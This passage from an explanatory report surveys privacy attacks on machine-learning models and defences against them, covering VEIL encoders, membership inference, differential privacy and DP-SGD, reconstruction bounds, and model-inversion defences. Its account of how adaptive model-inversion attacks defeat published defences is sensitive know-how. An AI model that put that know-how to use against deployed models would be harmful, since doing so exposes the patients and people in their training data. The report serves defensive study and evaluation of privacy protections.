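Gu and Chen acknowledge this risk in the GDI paper but point out that an attacker who has pairs falls outside their threat model. According to Rojas and colleagues, the regression attack partly recovered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images in earlier tests.

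Rojas and colleagues tested medical images using blocks of two by two pixels, the easiest case for the attacker. They used a classifier trained on the original breast-tissue images to classify the reconstructions. It did no better than guessing with three pairs or fewer, at an F1 of about 0.50, and slightly worse with 100 pairs, at about 0.45. They suggest that the higher resolution and complexity of medical images make the matrices harder to estimate, but say they don't fully understand the result.

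The attack's failure is hard to reconcile with the algebra. Without noise, 100 pairs should be more than enough to find a matrix of four numbers, and more varied images should make this easier. Something else in the set-up, such as rounding or clipping the pixel values, may have made the attack fail. Until someone explains the failure, it is weak evidence that RMT would protect a hospital whose images had leaked. Rojas's co-authors include Gu and Chen, so the test was not independent.

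### Encoders that learn what to throw away

NeuraCrypt's encoder is random, but a provider can also train an encoder to keep only the information the task needs. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) proposes a system that does this, called VEIL. Its encoder stays inside the data owner's trusted network and turns each record into a short code. Everything outside that network, including the final classifier, handles only these codes. An earlier design by Ouaari and colleagues trained the encoder both to classify images and to allow their reconstruction, whereas VEIL normally leaves out the reconstruction aim.

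In one test, VEIL reduced each MNIST digit from 784 pixel values to two numbers. A simple classifier was 98.6% accurate on the two numbers and 92.4% on the original pixels. The comparison makes VEIL look better than it should, because its encoder is a deep network that has already done most of the classification.

VEIL would stop an ordinary domain search, because an attacker who reached the classifier's API could send it only two numbers, not a picture. However, Samuelson did not test domain inference, and doctors would still need a way to submit new photographs to the encoder.

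Samuelson argues that nobody can reverse the encoding, because many different records share each code. This rules out exact recovery but not a good approximation, just as a thumbnail shows what is in a photo even though the full image can't be recovered from it. Samuelson therefore also trained a network on matched pairs of records and codes to reconstruct the records. On eight datasets, it did no better than always guessing a typical record.

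The membership inference tests are more relevant to unnamed APIs because Samuelson ran them both with and without the true label, and someone attacking an unnamed API may not know which output corresponds to the true label. The table shows how many of the eight models leaked membership to a statistically significant degree, compared with models protected by differential privacy, which adds noise during training.

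| Attacker | Differential privacy | VEIL |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true label | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Does not know the true label | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The two successful attacks beat guessing by only 1.3 and 3.1 percentage points. Without the label, the weaker attack still beat guessing by 1.1 points, but the result was no longer statistically significant. This is only slight evidence that withholding labels protects anyone.

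The results also provide little evidence of how well VEIL works. Its largest leak, on a set of company financial reports, was 6.4 points with the label and 5.5 without. Neither was statistically significant, but both were larger than the leaks that counted against differential privacy. Samuelson did not run the attacks on unprotected models, so it isn't clear that there was much leakage to prevent. The tests covered only the records used to train the final classifier, not those used to train the encoder.

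Other attacks on VEIL did succeed. An attacker who had some labelled codes to learn from could predict whether an MNIST digit was odd or even, with accuracy 35 points above the guessing baseline. This is unsurprising, since the code is designed to identify the digit. On four of the eight datasets, the classifier's output alone revealed something about an attribute that Samuelson had marked as sensitive. A hospital would have the same problem, because a code that is good for diagnosing melanoma has to contain information about melanoma.

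Samuelson, an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, ran all of these tests. VEIL is too new for its record to be compared with that of InstaHide, which seemed secure until outsiders tried to break it.

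## What protection remains if the attacker knows the domain?

Hiding the domain stops helping once an attacker works it out. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy, a guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows the domain. Model developers usually achieve it by adding noise during training, which makes the model less accurate.

### What differential privacy guarantees

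The idea is that training should produce much the same model whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give the standard definition. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

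The number ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. If δ is zero, including a patient's photograph can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, but about 3,000 times as likely when ε is 8. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the patient is in the data can become at most 73% sure at ε = 1, 88% sure at ε = 2 and 99.97% sure at ε = 8.

δ is a small allowance for failure, and it should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. A method that published each record with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.001, but it would expose about ten images from a dataset the size of HAM10000.

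The definition compares two training runs without referring to an attacker, and it must hold for every possible dataset. It therefore still applies if the attacker knows the domain, the training method and every other patient's record. The guarantee also holds after any later calculation on the model, so an attacker can't weaken it by combining the model with new auxiliary data or by using an attack that hasn't been invented yet.

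Differential privacy protects individual records but not what they have in common. A differentially private lesion classifier still has to recognise lesions, so an attacker can find its domain.

### Training with noise

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In ordinary training, the computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates the gradient of the loss and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. DP-SGD changes each step as follows:

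1. Pick each training record for the batch with a small probability q.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Add the gradients together, then add random noise with standard deviation Cσ to every number in the total.
5. Use the noisy total to adjust the weights.

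The limit stops an unusual photograph from changing the model much more than a typical one does, and the noise hides the change that remains. Hayes and colleagues give a rough formula for the privacy of T steps:

ε ≈ q √(T ln(1/δ)) / σ

With q = 0.01, 10,000 steps, δ = 0.00001 and σ = 1, ε is about 3.4. Doubling the noise halves it.

DP-SGD also removes one source of leakage from a stolen model file. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) explains that DP-SGD can't use batch normalisation, which mixes information from different images in a batch. The model therefore lacks the stored statistics that DeepInversion uses to reconstruct images.

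### Putting a number on the attacker's ignorance

A guarantee about probabilities doesn't directly give the chance that an attacker will reconstruct a hospital's photograph. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) connects the two through a property called reconstruction robustness. The paper assumes an attacker who has the model's weights, the training method and every training record except one. The missing record comes from a known prior, and a reconstruction succeeds if its error is no more than η. A training method is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no attack succeeds with probability above γ.

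Let κ be the chance that the best possible guess succeeds without the model. If δ is zero, then:

γ = κ · e<sup>ε</sup>

This attacker already knows every record except one, so a model trained without that record can't help infer it, and the chance of success is at most κ. Adding the missing record to the training data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e<sup>ε</sup>.

Hayes and colleagues give the example of a photograph showing a car, where the attacker wants only the four digits on its licence plate. There are 10,000 possibilities, so if all are equally likely, κ is 1 in 10,000. At ε = 2, the bound is about 7.4 in 10,000.

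The best formal argument for counting an attacker's ignorance as protection is that hiding the domain seems to lower κ. Suppose the attacker considers 50 domains equally likely, each with its own 10,000 candidates. Then κ is 1 in 500,000, and the bound falls to about 0.15 in 10,000. Dividing κ by 50 lowers the bound as much as reducing ε by ln 50, or about 3.9. A provider that hides the domain could apparently train with ε = 5.9, add much less noise, and get the same protection as with ε = 2 and a known domain.

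However, the gain shrinks quickly if the attacker has even partial information about the domain. Choosing among 50 domains takes only about 5.6 bits. If the attacker gives one domain a 30% chance instead of 2%, the best guess comes from that domain and κ is 0.3 in 10,000. The bound then falls by a factor of about 3 instead of 50.

The calculation also applies the theorem outside its assumptions. Balle and colleagues assume an attacker who has all the other training records and so already knows the domain. The first step of their proof is that a model trained without the missing record doesn't help this attacker. That step fails for an attacker who doesn't know the domain, who can learn from such a model that the other records are photographs of lesions. Differential privacy limits only what the one record adds, so an attacker can infer the domain and get back to the original bound of 7.4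 in 10,000 without violating the guarantee.

A provider who relied on the lower figure would then have less protection than expected, and the amount of noise is fixed once training ends. With ε = 5.9 and a known domain, the bound is about 365 in 10,000. The provider could retrain with more noise, but anyone who had already stolen the old model would still have it.

In practice, DP-SGD has a δ above zero, so the simple formula doesn't strictly apply. Balle and colleagues also prove a version for Rényi differential privacy, a variant with an extra parameter α that suits DP-SGD better:

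γ = (κ · e<sup>ε</sup>)<sup>(α−1)/α</sup>

In this variant, with α = 10 and ε = 2, the licence-plate bound is about 15 in 10,000. Spreading the attacker's guesses over 50 domains would divide that bound by 34 instead of 50.

Hayes and colleagues calculated tighter limits on the attacker's chance of success directly from the settings of DP-SGD. They gave the attacker ten candidates and set ε to 4. The simple formula gives a limit of 0.1 × e<sup>4</sup>, or 5.5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Their limit was about 20% when each step used 1% of the data and 35% when each step used 99%. Their best attack succeeded about 15% and 32% of the time, so the limits were close to the real risk. Two models with the same ε can therefore differ a good deal in how well they resist reconstruction.

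### Attackers who know only the format

Balle and colleagues prove that if a model is trained with differential privacy, an attacker who knows little more about a training record than its size and range of values has almost no chance of reconstructing it, even if ε is large. An API usually reveals the size and range even when it doesn't name the domain.

The attacker in this analysis knows only that the record is a list of d numbers whose length as a vector is at most 1, and treats all such lists as equally likely. A guess has at most a 0.5<sup>d</sup> chance of landing within 0.5 of the real record. For ten numbers, that is about 1 in 1,000. For a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, which has 12,288 numbers, the chance is so small that the bound on the attacker's success would stay negligible at ε = 8,000.

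That figure should not reassure any hospital. The bound applies to an attacker who knows less than almost anyone who would attack a model. Nearly all the lists this attacker considers would look like static, and someone who only guesses that the model takes photographs can rule them out.

Still, experiments suggest that little noise is needed against an attack that uses no prior. Hayes and colleagues tested one that assumed only the target image's size and pixel range, although it had access to every other training image and every noisy gradient from training. It began to work well between ε = 100 and ε = 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

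*Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors* (Ziller, Riess and colleagues, 2024) studies a more active attacker. The researchers had federated learning in mind, where organisations such as hospitals train a shared model by exchanging gradients instead of records. The attacker can change the model but knows only how many numbers each record contains.

This attacker replaces the model with a weighted sum of the pixels. The gradient of a weighted sum with respect to its weights is just the list of pixels, so the hospital would unknowingly send back the image itself. With DP-SGD, it sends a shrunken image with noise added. The expected correlation between the real image and the attacker's copy is then at most:

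1 / √(1 + Nσ²)

Here N is the number of values in the record. The table compares this limit with the success of a worst-case attacker who only has to pick the right one from a list of ten candidates. In every row, σ is 1.

| Values in the record | Steps observed | Highest expected correlation, knowing only the size | Chance of picking the right one of ten candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 30.2% | 38.9% |
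| 1,000 | 1 | 3.2% | 38.9% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.3% | 38.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10.0% | 97.0% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 99.5% | 100.0% |

The last two columns measure different things, so only their overall patterns can be compared. An attacker's ignorance of the domain protects large images well, but it protects short records, such as a row in a bank's table, much less. It stops helping if the attacker can observe the same record many times. An attacker who knew the pictures were faces could probably also use software trained on faces to clean up a noisy copy, and these limits don't account for that.

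### The argument over worst-case attackers

Several researchers think the standard assumptions overstate the danger. Ziller and colleagues argue that an attacker who already has the target record on a list of candidates has no reason to reconstruct it. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) says that an attacker who knows every record but one is often "far too strong" for choosing ε in practice. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) acknowledges that analysts traditionally assume the attacker has unrealistic knowledge because this simplifies the proofs.

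*Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026) points out that guarding against an attacker who knows too much requires a lot of noise, which makes the results less useful. In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) call existing ways of translating ε into concrete risks "overly pessimistic and inconsistent". They offer bounds that a provider can adjust to how likely the attacker would be to succeed without the model.

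*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) accepts that well-informed attackers may be unrealistic but says some uses need worst-case protection. Balle and colleagues point out that a defence against a well-informed attacker also works against an ignorant one. They think it is safer to assume the attacker has the right prior, since an attacker with the wrong one can only do worse. They also regard privacy through obscurity as bad practice.

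The critics are right that nobody is likely to have every other patient's photograph, but this doesn't justify counting a secret domain as protection. Cummings and colleagues' more realistic attacker doesn't know the other records but does know the population they came from, which normally includes knowing the type of data. A hospital can reasonably assume that an outsider lacks 10,014 private photographs, but assuming that the outsider will never think of skin lesions is much riskier.

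### How much accuracy the noise costs

Early success on everyday pictures made the drawbacks of differential privacy look smaller than they are for medical images. Mokhtari and colleagues ran tests on EyePACS, a set of eye photographs graded for diabetic damage, with 35,126 training images. Their best model was pretrained on public ImageNet pictures, then trained on the eye photographs with DP-SGD. The table also includes news classifiers from *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), which adapted two language models with a billion parameters each.

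| Task | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease, after training on public pictures (AUC) | 69.3% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| Eye disease, without public pictures (AUC) | 63.7% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| News topics, Llama 3.2 (accuracy) | – | 75.3% | 77.1% | 90.1% |
| News topics, VaultGemma (accuracy) | – | 82.5% | 83.9% | 90.7% |

An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. For eye disease, privacy reduces performance by more than the gap between the last two columns, because the best published model without privacy reached 95.1%.

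Public images help less when the private ones look unusual. One large public model classified CIFAR-10 with 99.75% accuracy without seeing any of the dataset's training images, but did no better than guessing on EyePACS. Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that progress on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to medical images.

The hospital's data are harder still, because there are few images and most show moles. Huang and Xie (2025), in *Steps Adaptive Decay DPSGD*, explain that rare diagnoses tend to produce large gradients, which DP-SGD shrinks, so the model learns mainly from the common class. They cite earlier work on HAM10000 that found a Matthews correlation (0% for guessing, 100% for a perfect classifier) of 15.6% at ε = 1, 37.5% at ε = 8 and 42.8% at ε = 20.

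Huang and Xie start with less noise and looser limits on the gradients, then add more noise and tighten the limits as training goes on. They report accuracy about one percentage point higher than a similar method's at ε = 3, 8 and 16. However, they set δ to 0.001, which is about 10/n, where n is the number of images in the dataset. By the usual standard, that δ is too large to protect individual patients.

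*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) proposes a different method and tests it on several datasets, including DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images. The method is meant to protect the images but not their diagnoses, and it adds noise to the model's output probabilities during training instead of to the gradients. The proof seems to be mistaken, because it treats each weight update as if it depended on the image only through the noisy probabilities. In a neural network, the update to each layer also depends on the signals the image produces in that layer, and the method adds no noise to those. If the proof is mistaken, the stated ε doesn't apply to the finished model. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that mistakes in such proofs are notoriously easy to make, and their public leaderboard lists results as unverified until someone checks them.

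Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), trained with ε of at most 2, is the largest test of training a language model with differential privacy from the beginning. It scored 51.8% on a set of easy science questions and 11.2% on trivia, compared with 71.3% and 39.8% for a similar model without privacy. Google says it performs about as well as models without privacy from about five years earlier. Google's researchers found no memorised text when they prompted it with about a million training passages, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. The guarantee covers one passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so a fact that appears in many documents gets less protection.

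### Defences against model inversion

Differential privacy is poorly suited to defending against model inversion because it protects individual records, while inversion recovers what a whole class looks like. If a face recogniser trains on 20 photographs of someone with ε = 2 for each photograph, the guarantee for that person weakens to ε = 40. Researchers have therefore developed separate defences, but the evidence for these comes from tests, not a comparable proof.

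The recent tests use white-box attackers who know that the model recognises faces and have a good face generator. Several defences were supposed to work by making the model's internal signals depend less on the training images. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, tested this explanation in three ways:

- They measured the dependence directly. The most effective defences did not noticeably reduce it, and when they adjusted one defence so that it did, the attack worked slightly better than before.
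- They shuffled the training labels, so that a model could learn them only by memorising the images. It memorised 99.6% of them, yet the attack failed.
- They deleted more than 97% of the pixels in every training image. The attack still worked about as well.

Torp and colleagues think the defences work by accidentally making a classifier rely on faint patterns that predict the right person but mean nothing to a human, rather than on visible features such as the shape of a nose. A model that relies on these patterns gives an attacker few visible features to reconstruct. To test this, they trained a model to prefer such patterns, a method they call AT-AT, and attack accuracy fell from 84% to 6.5%. However, tiny changes to a picture can then change the model's answer. This could be dangerous in a lesion classifier, which should give the same diagnosis when the lighting changes slightly.

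The same group then tested whether the other defences had only beaten one particular attack. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) kept the models and the face generator the same. They changed only the loss that the attack minimises and the size of its initial steps, which they made ten times larger. The table shows some of the results on FaceScrub.

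| Defence | Accuracy of the model | Success of the standard attack | Success of the best attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| AT-AT | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

NegLS had looked strong because it weakens the gradients that the standard attack follows. The new loss kept those gradients from fading, and the attack's success rate rose more than sixfold. On CelebA, though, success against NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. The changes helped in 25 of 26 cases across two datasets and 13 kinds of model. The exception was AT-AT on FaceScrub, though the changes were simple and an attack designed specifically for AT-AT might do better.

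The scores also depend on which classifier evaluates the reconstructions. For one model trained to resist small changes to its inputs, the usual classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while a classifier trained in a similar way to the model recognised 90.1% of the same images. For the undefended model, the same switch lowered the score from 82.3% to 46.3%. A hospital shouldn't rely on a defence that has been tested with only one attack and one evaluation classifier.

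### Blurring the answers at query time

A provider can also change how the service answers without changing the model. In *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the server makes many noisy copies of each input, classifies them all and returns the most common class. Small changes to an input then rarely change the answer.

This disrupts BREP-MI, the label-only attack that reconstructs faces by testing points around an image to see which ones change the answer. If nearby points all return the same class, the attacker can't tell which way to move. Jin and colleagues report that the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 4%. With a milder setting, the model was 98.4% accurate and the attack succeeded 21% of the time. A model trained with DP-SGD resisted the attack about as well only when its accuracy fell to 61.7%.

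That comparison doesn't make the method a replacement for differential privacy. It guarantees that an observer can hardly distinguish the submitted input from similar ones, but it provides no formal guarantee about the training records. BREP-MI's attacker might also regain some success by testing points further away, much as Smith and colleagues' larger steps defeated other defences. Someone who steals the model file can run it without the noise. The method also doesn't prevent copying the model through the API, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, so white-box attacks on a copy remain possible.
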